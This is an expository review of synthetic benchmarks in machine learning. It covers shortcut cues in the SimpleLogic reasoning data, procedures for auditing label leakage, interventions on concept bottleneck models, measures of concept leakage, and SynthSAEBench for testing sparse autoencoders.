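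Each problem lists some facts, some rules and a query. For example, the facts might state that Alice is kind, and the rules that anyone kind is calm and that anyone calm and tall is rich. The query asks whether Alice is rich. To find the label, a program repeatedly applies the rules to everything proved so far. It proves that Alice is calm but never that she is tall, so the label is False. The adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, has up to four times as many rules, and requires up to six steps of reasoning.

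Zhang and colleagues studied BERT, a language model released in 2018. They set its weights by hand to solve every problem of up to ten steps, which showed that the model was large enough for the task. They then trained BERT on problems sampled in two ways. Rule-first sampling draws the facts and rules, then computes the label. Label-first sampling sets which adjectives are true, then draws facts and rules consistent with that. Either method can produce every problem in SimpleLogic. Each dataset had 560,000 examples.

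On problems sampled like its training data, BERT was almost perfect. On the other kind, its accuracy fell sharply. The table shows the results for problems that take six steps:

| Training data | Tested on rule-first | Tested on rule-first, balanced | Tested on label-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Rule-first, balanced | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |
| Label-first | 69.2% | not reported | 99.0% |

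Training on both kinds of problem together didn't solve this. The model scored 95.6% on a similar mixture, but 55.2% on label-first problems that Zhang and colleagues had altered slightly to allow more alternative proofs. The laws of logic are the same in every dataset, so the model must have learned something that depends on how the problems were sampled.

One such cue is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never undo a proof, so a query is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. Among rule-first problems, 49.9% of those with 38 rules had the label True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. The number of facts is a cue for the same reason. The average length of the rules is also a cue, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. All three are distractors, because the program that computes the labels never measures them. But they depend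 on the facts and rules that determine the label, so the builder can't draw them independently, as with a tile's colour.

Zhang and colleagues removed the first cue by discarding examples until half of the problems with any given number of rules were True. To keep the dataset's size and its mix of rule counts, they had to start with more examples, 1/(2q) times as many when only a share q of them has the rarer label. Balancing problems with up to 80 rules took 5.6 million examples, ten times the original number, and going up to 110 rules would have taken more than a hundred times the original number.

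A model trained on the balanced dataset in the table did 10.8 points better on label-first problems than the original model, so removing one cue, the number of rules, helped. The original model also scored 7.2 points lower on balanced problems than on unbalanced ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that only its reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop, but the model trained on balanced data, which had no such cue to learn, also scored 2.6 points lower on balanced problems. These problems may therefore be somewhat harder for other reasons.

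Removing several cues at once is much more expensive, because together they predict the label better than any one of them does:

| Problems with | Share labelled True | Examples needed, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| the same, and an average rule length between 2.65 and 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| the same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

These multiples are minimums, since other combinations may be even less balanced. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues is computationally infeasible and that many are too complex to list.

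How much data must be discarded depends partly on the method, however. A builder could ask two queries about each set of facts and rules, one provable and one not. Every count of facts or rules would then appear equally often with True and False, without the builder discarding most of the data. This would leave out sets where every adjective is provable, so the mix of rule counts would change unless the builder corrected for it. It also wouldn't remove cues that involve the query. For instance, a query that is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule is always False. But the builder could then concentrate on a smaller group of cues.

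### An audit procedure

The basic test for a leak is to train a model on the distractors alone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual version for datasets whose inputs have several parts. The researcher picks one part, removes the rest from the training and test examples, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy. The paper applies this test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 88.3% for a model that saw both and about a third for guessing.

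A synthetic generator allows a more thorough audit, because the builder can change concepts and distractors separately:

1. List every distractor, including by-products that show up only in the finished files, such as brightness, text length and the similarity of answer choices.
2. Train a flexible model to predict the label from all the distractors together. For pictures or texts, replace each example's concepts with a random concept vector, keep its distractors and its label, and render it again. Any success must then come from the distractors.
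3. Repeat the training with shuffled labels, as in a permutation test, to find out how well the same procedure does by chance.
4. If the model beats the shuffled versions, test the distractors one at a time to find the source.
5. Train a model on the benchmark in the normal way. Then re-render its test examples with the same concepts and new distractors, and count how many predictions change.
6. Publish the results together with the smallest leak that the test could have detected.

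Testing all the distractors together matters because a leak can involve several of them. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by adding code words to SNLI, one of three to each first sentence and one of three others to each second sentence. Each of the nine pairs of code words stands for one label:

| Code word in first sentence | B in second | D in second | F in second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | follows | neither | contradicts |
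| C | contradicts | follows | neither |
| E | neither | contradicts | follows |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use its code word to predict the label, but a model that sees both sentences can infer the label from the two code words. Feng and colleagues also found a less artificial case, in which the accuracy of a model that saw only the second sentence rose from 70.1% to 74.6% when they added the last noun of the first sentence to its input. The gain equals 15% of the examples the model had previously got wrong, although the added noun appears useless to a human reader.

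Even a joint test of all distractors can miss a leak that involves concepts, such as the red paint on tiles with flipped labels. For noisy labels, the builder should also train one model on the concepts and another on the concepts and distractors, and compare their log loss on new examples. A model that is too simple can also miss a leak, just as logistic regression can't use an exclusive-or of two concepts.

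Step 5 is needed because a leak in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that when the first sentences of SNLI examples were edited, models that saw both sentences used the first one effectively and often overcame the cues in the second. On the tiles where colour follows the stripes, re-rendering with colours decided by a coin toss would show whether a model relies on colour. A model that detects stripes would keep its accuracy, while one that relies on colour would fall from 97.5% to 87.5%.

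Testing 20 independent distractors separately at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if none of them carries label signal. The builder can divide the threshold by 20, as when testing many concepts, but this makes real leaks harder to detect, so it is best to begin with the joint test.

The size of the test set determines how small a leak the audit can detect. On 2,000 examples with two equally common labels, the standard error of a guessing model's accuracy is √(0.25/2,000), or 1.1 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 2.2 points. A measured accuracy of 51% is therefore compatible with no leak, but also with a leak that raises true accuracy to 53%. If a leak raised true accuracy to 52%, the test would detect it less than half the time. A leak must raise true accuracy to about 53.1% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

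Detecting a one-point leak with the same probability takes about 20,000 examples. Collecting that many real examples could be impractical, but a generator can usually produce them easily. A well-chosen measure can greatly reduce the number needed. Comparing the share of red tiles that are positive with the share of blue tiles that are positive would detect the leak through stripes with 80% probability on about 180 tiles, while unbalanced accuracy would never detect it.

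### What recent builders checked

Builders often show that a distractor is irrelevant to the rule and treat that as enough evidence that it carries no label signal. In four benchmarks with quite different distractors, none of the builders appears to have trained a model on the distractors alone to test whether they predict the label, although some ran related checks.

Skirzyński and colleagues state that the colours of their robots carry no information about the label. This is true in the long run if the program picks colour schemes without regard to the robot. But with 71 colour schemes and 3,800 training pictures, the simplest estimate of that information would be about 0.013 bits by chance, not far below the 0.02 bits that the knees alone provide. It would be easy to test how well colour alone predicts the label on the 10,000 test pictures, with a margin of error of about one percentage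 point.

*DISCOVERYBENCH* (2024) tests whether language models can discover relationships in tables of data. A language model generates its 903 synthetic tasks by inventing a hypothesis, the columns needed to verify it, formulas that link those columns, and distractor columns that don't belong to the hypothesis. A program samples the starting columns and computes the others from the formulas. It then adds noise to each value independently, so the noise shouldn't reveal which columns matter.

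Keeping the distractor columns out of the formulas makes them irrelevant to the target, but they can still correlate with it if the program doesn't sample them separately from the relevant columns. Even independent distractors can correlate with the target by chance, and a system that searches a table for relationships is more likely to find such a correlation because it in effect runs many tests. The language model that invents the distractors may also choose names that sound unrelated to the question, so a system could rule them out without looking at the data.

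Testing models without the data would help to detect this. The builders ran such a test on the benchmark's other part, 264 tasks based on published research, by asking language models to guess the hypothesis from the description and the question alone. Llama-3 scored 11.5 out of 100 without the data and between 11.5 and 13.5 with it, except when the builders gave it feedback on its score. They wanted to check whether models had memorised the publications. They report no result without data for the synthetic tasks, where it would show how much the wording reveals.

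*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates logic problems in which a model must decide whether a conclusion is True, False or Unknown given some premises. It makes the problems harder by adding up to 20 distractor rules. Some copy a real rule but replace one property with a new one. Others link an existing property to one to four new ones.

They define a distractor rule as one that leaves the label of every possible conclusion unchanged. Taken literally, this definition allows only rules that already follow from the premises. Any other rule changes at least one label, because a conclusion that repeats the rule goes from Unknown or False to True. The definition makes sense if it covers only conclusions about the original properties. Copied rules then meet it, since nothing else in the premises restricts the new property.

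Zheng and colleagues also check each finished problem. A language model translates the logic into English and back, and a theorem prover then confirms that the label is still correct with the distractor rules included. This is strong evidence that the rules don't change the label, but it doesn't test whether they help predict it. The benchmark has equal numbers of True, False and Unknown problems for each number of distractor rules, so that number alone doesn't predict the label, unlike the number of rules in SimpleLogic. Zheng and colleagues also shuffle the premises so that their order doesn't help predict the label.

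The form of the conclusion may be a more serious leak, because the formulas for generating conclusions differ by label. A True conclusion has the form "if these properties hold, then at least one of those does", while a False one lists some properties that hold and others that don't. An Unknown conclusion uses only one side of the "if … then" statement. The sample problems that Zheng and colleagues print follow this pattern. The True conclusion begins "For every food item, if", the False one begins "There exists an animal", and the Unknown one is a plain statement about every natural number.

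If most of the 2,880 problems look like this, a classifier that sees only the conclusion could do much better than the 33% expected from guessing. The theorem prover can't detect this leak because every label is correct. The leak probably made little difference to the models that Zheng and colleagues evaluated, which answered from a prompt and had no obvious way to learn the pattern. It would matter much more for a model trained on these problems.

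The benchmark in Shepard (2026), *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tests whether a language model uses a correction when it also has an outdated text. Accuracy on questions that combine two facts falls as other corrections are added, which might be due only to the extra length. To test this, Shepard also ran the model with filler sentences of the same total length that correct nothing. Shepard checked a sample of 3,000 filler sentences and found that none matched the pattern of a correction or contained either the right answer or the outdated one.

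If an audit of 3,000 random sentences finds no faults, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 sentences is faulty. A collection of 512 sentences could still have up to a 40% chance of containing at least one faulty sentence. A search for patterns may also miss a correction in unusual wording. The audit checks only the content of the sentences, so it doesn't test whether some other property of them is associated with the answer.

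Shepard tested whether the model could answer the questions without the text, and removed the ones it could. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, the model was right between 20.9% and 24.7% of the time without the text, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing. Removing questions the model guessed correctly by luck, along with those it knew, would produce this result. This leaves a faint cue, because at 20.9%, someone who avoided the model's preferred answer and picked one of the other three at random would be right 26.4% of the time.

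Shepard also reports the smallest difference that each comparison could reliably detect. This is about 10 points for two methods tested on the same 200 questions, when exactly one method is right on a quarter of them. Audits of distractors rarely include such a figure, and without it a reader can't tell whether an audit found no signal because the dataset is clean or because the test was too small.

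## What these benchmarks have shown about models, and how far it carries over

Skirzyński and colleagues used their robots to find out when a CBM is more useful than an ordinary neural network. The main reason to prefer a CBM is that people can correct its concepts, so the researchers compared the network with the CBM after such interventions. The network labelled 88% of the test robots correctly, and whether a CBM could beat that depended mainly on the list of concepts.

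### Five concept lists and four models

The researchers trained each model on five lists:

- The true list has seven concepts from the labelling rule, including whether the feet are pointy or flat.
- The sampled list has 12, because it replaces "pointy feet" with the six foot subtypes that annotators would see in the training pictures.
- The machine-labelled list has the same 12 concepts, but the vision-language model CLIP supplies their training values.
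- The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the fourth list.
- The fifth list contains single words, which CLIP ranked.

Besides the standard CBM, they tested three variants that can use more of the picture than the listed concepts:

- A concept embedding model (CEM) learns two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to the predicted probability.
- A probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) represents each concept as a normal distribution over vectors, which lets it express uncertainty.
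- An energy-based CBM (ECBM) learns concepts and labels together. It predicts the label from the picture until someone intervenes, and from the concepts afterwards.

Corrections came from three sources: the true values, a simulated expert who is right about every concept 80% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which saw a larger version of the picture. The program selected robots for which a correction had an estimated chance of more than 20% of changing the predicted label. It then corrected up to one, up to three or all of their concepts. The table gives average accuracy over ten random seeds, before interventions and after correcting all concepts with true values:

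| Model | True list, before | True list, after | Sampled list, before | Sampled list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

With the true list, the CBM scores below the ordinary network before any corrections and about 4 points above it after all of them. Most of the gain comes from correcting the knees, which the CBM's detector can't recognise. With the sampled list, the CBM is still about 2 points below the network after every correction.

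The difference comes from the four in ten test robots with unseen feet, because the sampled list can't record the shape of those feet. After all corrections, the CBM with this list correctly classified 92% of robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with unseen feet. With the true list, the figures were 93% and 91%.

### What the other architectures did with the missing concept

The three variants could in principle infer the foot shape from the picture, but none outperformed the ordinary network on the sampled list. Because Skirzyński and colleagues knew which concept was missing, they could look for it inside each model.

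A probe was trained to tell pointy feet from flat ones using the vectors that the CEM computes for the six foot concepts. When the probe was trained and tested on robots with feet the CEM had not seen in training, it was right more than 99% of the time on each of four seeds, so the vectors do contain the information. When it was trained on familiar feet instead, its accuracy on unseen feet was 90%, 58%, 48% and 30%. The CEM's label predictor faces the same difficulty, since it also learned only from familiar feet. On the seed where the probe reached 90%, the CEM labelled 83% of robots with unseen feet correctly, compared with 71 to 74% on the other three.

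ProbCBM has a different problem. An intervention replaces the vector ProbCBM computed from the picture with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". ProbCBM trains these two vectors to match its concept detector, so if the detector can't recognise knees, the vectors for "knees" and "no knees" are almost the same. Correcting the "knees" label then removes information that came from the picture and adds very little.

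The consequences are worse when one class is rare. Under the robots' sparse rule, 87.5% of robots are Glorps, and ProbCBM classified every robot as a Glorp. Correcting one concept per selected robot left ProbCBM's accuracy at 87.5%, while the same corrections raised the standard CBM's from 83.9% to 95.2%. An expert who used ProbCBM to find the rare Drents could correct a wrong concept and see no effect on the label.

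ECBM uses one internal representation of the picture for both concepts and labels. When the researchers retrained it on the sampled list without concept learning, its accuracy before interventions rose by about 8 points on average over four seeds. They conclude that learning an incomplete list made the representation less useful for predicting the label. Incompleteness may be only part of the reason, because accuracy also rose by about 6 points on robots with familiar feet, which the sampled list describes fully. Learning six separate foot subtypes from small pictures may also have lowered accuracy.

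### Who makes the corrections

The simulated expert and Gemini were each right about 80% of the concepts, but with the true list and at most one correction per robot, the expert's corrections raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, while Gemini's lowered it to 83.9%. Gemini's errors were concentrated on the knees, where it did no better than guessing and where the CBM most needed correction.

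Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by swapping only the two sets of answers about knees. After the swap, accuracy was 84.0% with the expert's corrections and 88.5% with Gemini's. With the true list, swapping their answers on any other concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Average accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing someone to correct a model. Their accuracy on the concepts the model gets wrong would be a better one.

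A sensible-looking restriction on the label predictor can also remove most of the benefit of corrections. The researchers required the weight on knees to be zero or positive, as a practitioner might do after noticing that both kinds of robot have knees. The true weight is negative, so training set it to zero. The restricted CBM was more accurate before corrections because it ignored a concept it could not detect. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted CBM, which ended up more accurate.

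### Why true values can make predictions worse

Interventions mostly lowered accuracy on the three lists with machine-made concepts or values. For these lists, the researchers used a label-free CBM, whose concept values are CLIP's scores. When they replaced all the concept values of the selected robots with the true ones, the CBM's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% on the machine-labelled list, from 72.7% to 64.1% on Gemini's list and from 74.2% to 68.4% on CLIP's list.

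To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers. If a detector gives a concept a score of 0.7, its answer is "present", so the intervention sets the concept to "present". No answer changes, so a model that uses only the answers should make the same prediction as before. The leaky tile model would fail this test. Its "striped" scores differ for squares and triangles, and the intervention replaces them with the same value, which removes the hidden information about shape.

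The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received an intervention:

| Concept list | CBM, own answers | CBM, true values | CEM, own answers | CEM, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.0 | +25.4 | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Sampled | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Machine-labelled | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Gemini's | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| CLIP's | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 |

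On the machine-made lists, intervening with a model's own answers lowers its accuracy about as much as intervening with the true ones. The researchers conclude that these models rely on concept leakage, which any intervention removes. The CBM's equal figures on the last two lists suggest that its answers already matched the reference values, so there was nothing to correct.

Using the CEM's own answers lowers its accuracy even on the true list, so leakage alone doesn't distinguish good lists from bad ones. The lists differ in how much correct values help. The effect of true values minus the effect of the CEM's own answers is 34 points for the true list and 27 for the sampled one, but only 1 to 3 for the machine-made lists. Correct values make up for the lost information only when the label depends strongly on the concepts.

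Part of the loss may instead come from giving the label predictor unfamiliar input. In the label-free CBM, an intervention moves a concept's score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training scores. A robot with many corrected concepts then has a combination of extreme scores that the label predictor may never have seen. Retraining the label predictor on such combinations would help to test this explanation. Accuracy would recover if the problem was unfamiliar input, but not if the graded scores held information that the yes-or-no answers lack.

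### Measuring concept leakage

The test with a model's own answers measures the harm that leakage does under interventions. Other methods estimate the amount of leaked information directly. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds:

- Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label, compared with the concept's true value.
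- Interconcept leakage is the extra information that predicted concepts carry about each other, compared with their true values.

For example, a tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far it has spread. The two are correlated but have separate clinical definitions. If a model's output for grade also encodes stage, it will mislead a doctor who reads it as grade alone.

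Parisini and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy after interventions is a reliable sign of leakage in CBMs, but that good performance after interventions doesn't rule leakage out. They also criticise an earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, which involves training small networks to predict one concept from the representation of another. The score is fairly high even for CBMs that pass only yes-or-no concepts to a separately trained label predictor, where leakage should be zero. It also varies a lot across repeated runs on the same model.

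Skirzyński and colleagues applied the two newer measures to their models on the sampled list, using one seed:

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The CEM's scores are about twice those of the CBM, which fits the claim by Parisini and colleagues that CEMs leak substantially whatever their settings. ECBM's score is low enough to be almost perfect, but only because the model predicts the label from the picture, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the concepts explain the prediction. The CBM's score is also hard to interpret, since the researchers trained its concept detectors without the labels. A small positive value may reflect accidental correlations between the detectors' outputs and other parts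 of the robot.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* uses the conditional measure introduced earlier, I(y; ĉ | c). To estimate it, a researcher trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then compares their log losses.

The paper tests the estimate on synthetic data with an adjustable leak. Each input is 500 or 2,500 random numbers. The first b numbers influence the true concepts, and the others create the leak, so raising b leaves less information to leak. Across 30 values of b, with five runs each, the estimates mostly fell as b rose. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the steadiest results of the three types of classifier. Some estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be, which shows how much error the classifiers can introduce.

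A falling trend is a fairly weak test, because a measure that always gave twice the true leakage would pass it. A synthetic generator allows a stricter test. The builder could calculate the exact leakage for a small example with known probabilities and compare the estimate with it.

### When leakage is benign

Corrections can be harmless even when leakage is high. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign and proposes two conditions for this. Sufficiency means that the model keeps all the information the input provides about the label beyond what the listed concepts provide. Localisation means that a concept's information is in the part of the model that changes when someone corrects that concept.

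In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can fail to help even when these conditions hold. Suppose, for example, that half of all tiles are striped and the label records only whether a tile is striped. The detector is wrong about the stripes on a random 10% of tiles, and an extra, unnamed output is 1 on exactly those tiles. The label predictor has learned to flip the detector's stripe value whenever this output is 1, so every label is correct. If a user corrects the stripe value on those tiles, the predictor still flips it, so those labels become wrong and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

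Both conditions hold exactly in this example. The stripes alone determine the label, so there is no further information to retain. Once the additional output is known, the detector's value for stripes provides one bit about the label, as the true value does. Verghese and colleagues prove more generally that corrections can raise the loss by any chosen amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. They use squared error, which has no upper limit. On yes-or-no labels the damage is limited, but it can affect every example that a user corrects.

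One remedy is to train the model to also reduce the label error that remains after someone has corrected every concept, but this doesn't protect a user who corrects only some of them. On the robots' sampled list, ProbCBM's accuracy fell from 86.1% without corrections to 84.7% with up to one and 83.3% with up to three, then returned to 86.1% with all concepts corrected. Comparing accuracy only before and after full correction would have missed this drop.

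Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for any single correction that increases the label error. Training with both penalties made harmful partial corrections much rarer and smaller, with little effect on accuracy. They also found more harm when the concept list was less complete. Whether a given amount of leakage is benign thus depends on which corrections people will make, which a leakage score doesn't measure.

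### Sudoku boards that a model can leave to a person

The Sudoku benchmark tests a different use, in which a model handles the easy cases and defers the rest to a person. Skirzyński and colleagues required models to be correct on 99% of the boards they label. They define work saved as the share of boards the model labels, minus the average share of concepts that people verify. If a model labels 84% of boards and people verify three of the 27 concepts on a fifth of all boards, work saved is about 82%.

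| Model | 50 pixels per cell, no help | Up to three concepts verified | 10 pixels per cell, no help | Up to three concepts verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 58.8% | 66.6% |
| CEM | 72.5% | 80.5% | 36.4% | 41.6% |
| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| ECBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 34.5% | 54.0% |
| Ordinary network | 2.6% | – | 4.3% | – |

Concept-based models save far more work than the ordinary network, though the savings shrink as the digits get blurrier. Verifying every concept can also reduce the savings. For the standard CBM at 50 pixels, it lowers the work saved to 74.5%, because people do more checking and many boards remain undecided. Even with the correct values of all 27 concepts, the CBM's label predictor gives an invalid board with two broken constraints an 89% chance of being valid. A builder who knows the rule for valid boards could put it in the model,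 so that the model could decide every board once all the concepts are correct.

The comparison with the ordinary network favours the CBM in two other ways. The CBM's detectors receive the digits already grouped into rows, columns and blocks, and each of the 600 training boards comes with 27 concept values as well as a label. The ordinary network has to discover the groups from 600 labels. Its poor result may be due more to the lack of this help than to the lack of a concept layer.

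The 99% target also makes the results unstable. The researchers used 200 validation boards to set the threshold for deferring. A model that labels 160 of them meets the target with one mistake but misses it with two. The standard errors in the table reach 12 points. At a target of 95%, the CBM saves 94.8% of the work at 50 pixels and 77.4% at 10 pixels without any help, so the effect of resolution doesn't depend on the strictest target.

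### Two real datasets

Skirzyński and colleagues repeated one of their robot experiments, the comparison of human and machine-made concept values, on two datasets of real pictures. Derm7pt contains pictures of skin lesions that clinicians annotated with seven concepts. From CUB, they took about 1,400 photographs of 25 bird species, each with its original annotations of 312 concepts. On each dataset, they trained one CBM on the human annotations and one label-free CBM on CLIP's scores, then corrected both with true values.

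| Dataset and source of concept values | No corrections | Up to one | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, clinicians | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt, CLIP | 69.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| CUB, annotators | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% |
| CUB, CLIP | 84.8% | 83.6% | 44.5% |

The effect of corrections goes in the same direction as it did for the robots. Corrections help CBMs trained on human annotations but not those trained on CLIP's scores. Annotation errors can't easily explain this difference, since corrections based on the same kind of annotation helped the first group.

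The evidence is still thin. The CUB results come from one seed, and the Derm7pt results from five seeds for the clinicians' concepts and three for CLIP's. The experiment shows that accuracy fell, but showing that leakage caused the fall would require repeating the test with the models' own answers. On CUB, the label-free CBM without corrections is more accurate than the other CBM with all 312 concepts corrected, so someone who needs only a species name would choose the label-free model and have no reason to intervene.

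Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding to carry over when the real task shares the mechanism that produced it. They predict, for example, that the Sudoku results will hold for checking official documents, where a document is valid only if it meets many conditions. They are less confident that the exact figures will carry over, and warn that real savings may be lower. This is a reasonable standard, but the mechanism can be hard to recognise in a real task. A hospital, for example, may not know that its list of findings lacks a subtype. The robot results suggest looking for a group of cases where predictions stay inaccurate after experts have corrected every concept.

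### Autoencoders and 16,384 known features

Synthetic data with known concepts can also test methods for finding concepts inside a trained model. At each step, a language model represents its text as a long vector of numbers, called an activation. Many researchers believe that this vector is roughly a sum of directions, one for each concept present, such as "dog" or "French", and they call these concepts features. A model can store more features than the vector has numbers if the features' directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

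A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features without being told what they are. Its encoder turns the activation a into a list of values f, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation:

- f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)
- â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ sets most latents to zero. Training keeps few latents active while making the reconstruction â close to a. Researchers hope each latent will then stand for one feature. Nobody can check this in a real language model, because the true features are unknown.

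Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore generate activations from 16,384 features that they choose themselves. There is no labelling rule, since the task is to recover the concepts. The program makes each activation as follows:

1. Switch features on or off by cutting correlated normal numbers at a threshold, as in the Gaussian recipe for concepts, with higher thresholds for rarer features.
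2. Draw a strength for each active feature.
3. Enforce a hierarchy among 10,880 of the features. A specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active, and at most one child of the same parent can be active.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength, and add everything up to obtain a vector of 768 numbers.

About 34 features are active at a time. The standard test trains SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million such vectors, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. Because the features are known, the researchers can measure how well an SAE's latents match them, as well as how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. To measure the match, they treat each latent as a detector of its closest feature and calculate its F1 score.

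Five patterns known from SAEs on real language models also appeared here:

- Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation from smaller sets of their latents, matched the features best despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but matched the features poorly.
- Ordinary classifiers trained on the true feature values detected features better than any SAE, with an average F1 of 0.97 compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.
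- Allowing more latents to be active found more occurrences of each feature but caused more false alarms.
- Two leading designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, performed almost equally well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found a new effect in matching pursuit SAEs. When they represented the same features in fewer dimensions, so that the feature directions overlapped more, most SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better, but their latents matched the features less well, apparently because these SAEs had learned to exploit the overlap. On a real language model, where the true features are unknown, the better reconstruction would have looked like progress.

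The five shared patterns support the claim that results carry over to language models, but the researchers already knew these patterns when they designed the benchmark. A prediction that someone later confirmed on a language model would be stronger evidence. The result on matching pursuit is a candidate, but its central claim is that the latents match the true features less well, and nobody can measure that in a language model.

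### Testing the tests

A synthetic benchmark can also show whether the scores researchers use on real language models measure the right thing. SAEBench, the standard collection of such scores, rates SAEs by indirect signs of quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six of its scores using both real and synthetic activations.

For the synthetic part, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven sparsity levels each. The audit also included three deliberately damaged SAEs and an artificial perfect one. Chanin replaced questions about real text with questions about known features, such as whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both active. As controls, Chanin used questions about rare features that an SAE of this size probably hasn't learned. A good score should rise with the true quality of the SAE.

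Two of the scores did badly:

- Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as profession and gender. It measures how much of the confusion disappears when the researcher switches off the latents most closely tied to the unwanted attribute.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation switches off the latents that matter most to a classifier for one class, and measures whether this harms that classifier more than classifiers for other classes.

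When the test switched off many latents, the first score tended to be higher for SAEs whose true quality was lower. On activations from Gemma-2-2b, a real language model, both scores fell during training when Chanin switched off 500 latents, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Repeating Targeted Probe Perturbation on the same SAE with 50 latents and new random seeds gave results that varied by 23% of their average. The most reliable of the six was a version of sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few latents. It uses 113 datasets, and its results varied by only 0.2%.

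For Spurious Correlation Removal, the synthetic and real tests point to the same fault, which is better evidence that the finding carries over than either test alone. The synthetic test could not include two other scores, because one needs natural-language descriptions and the other needs a real language model to intervene on.

Using the two benchmarks to support each other is somewhat circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite agreement with SAEBench results as evidence that their synthetic data are realistic, and the audit then uses the synthetic data to judge SAEBench. The tests on Gemma-2-2b reduce the circularity because they don't depend on the synthetic features. Work by a team that built neither the synthetic benchmark nor the audit could reduce it further.

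### The objection that synthetic worlds are too simple

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves raise the main objection, which is that their synthetic data may differ from real activations. Their features are straight directions, while some concepts in language models may have a more complicated geometry. The correlations and hierarchy among their features are simplified, and real activations may have properties that nobody has thought to include. No one knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so there is no sure way to choose realistic settings.

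They reply that the benchmark is a minimum standard. SAEs assume that features are directions, which is true of this data, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. That argument is persuasive. They also conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs and their training, not in the assumption, but this goes too far. The results show that SAEs would have difficulties even if the assumption were true of language models, but they don't show whether it is true. If it is false, that could cause further failures.

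The minimum standard also gives more weight to failure than to success, because a design that passes has handled only the easiest version of the task. Even a failure may not carry over to real tasks if the synthetic one lacks help that a real one would provide. For the robots, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the pretrained image network in the published ECBM code with a small one trained only on the robots. A pretrained network can already distinguish many shapes, so training on an incomplete concept list might harm it less.

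A second reply is to vary the synthetic world and see which results still hold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of the correlations, the frequency of the features, the depth of the hierarchy and how much a feature's strength varies. Matryoshka SAEs generally matched the features best, and matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the inputs best. But when feature strengths varied widely, the oldest design, which penalises the sum of all latents, learned the directions closest to the true ones. It would therefore help to estimate how much feature strengths vary in a particular language model's activations before relying on the usual ranking for that model.
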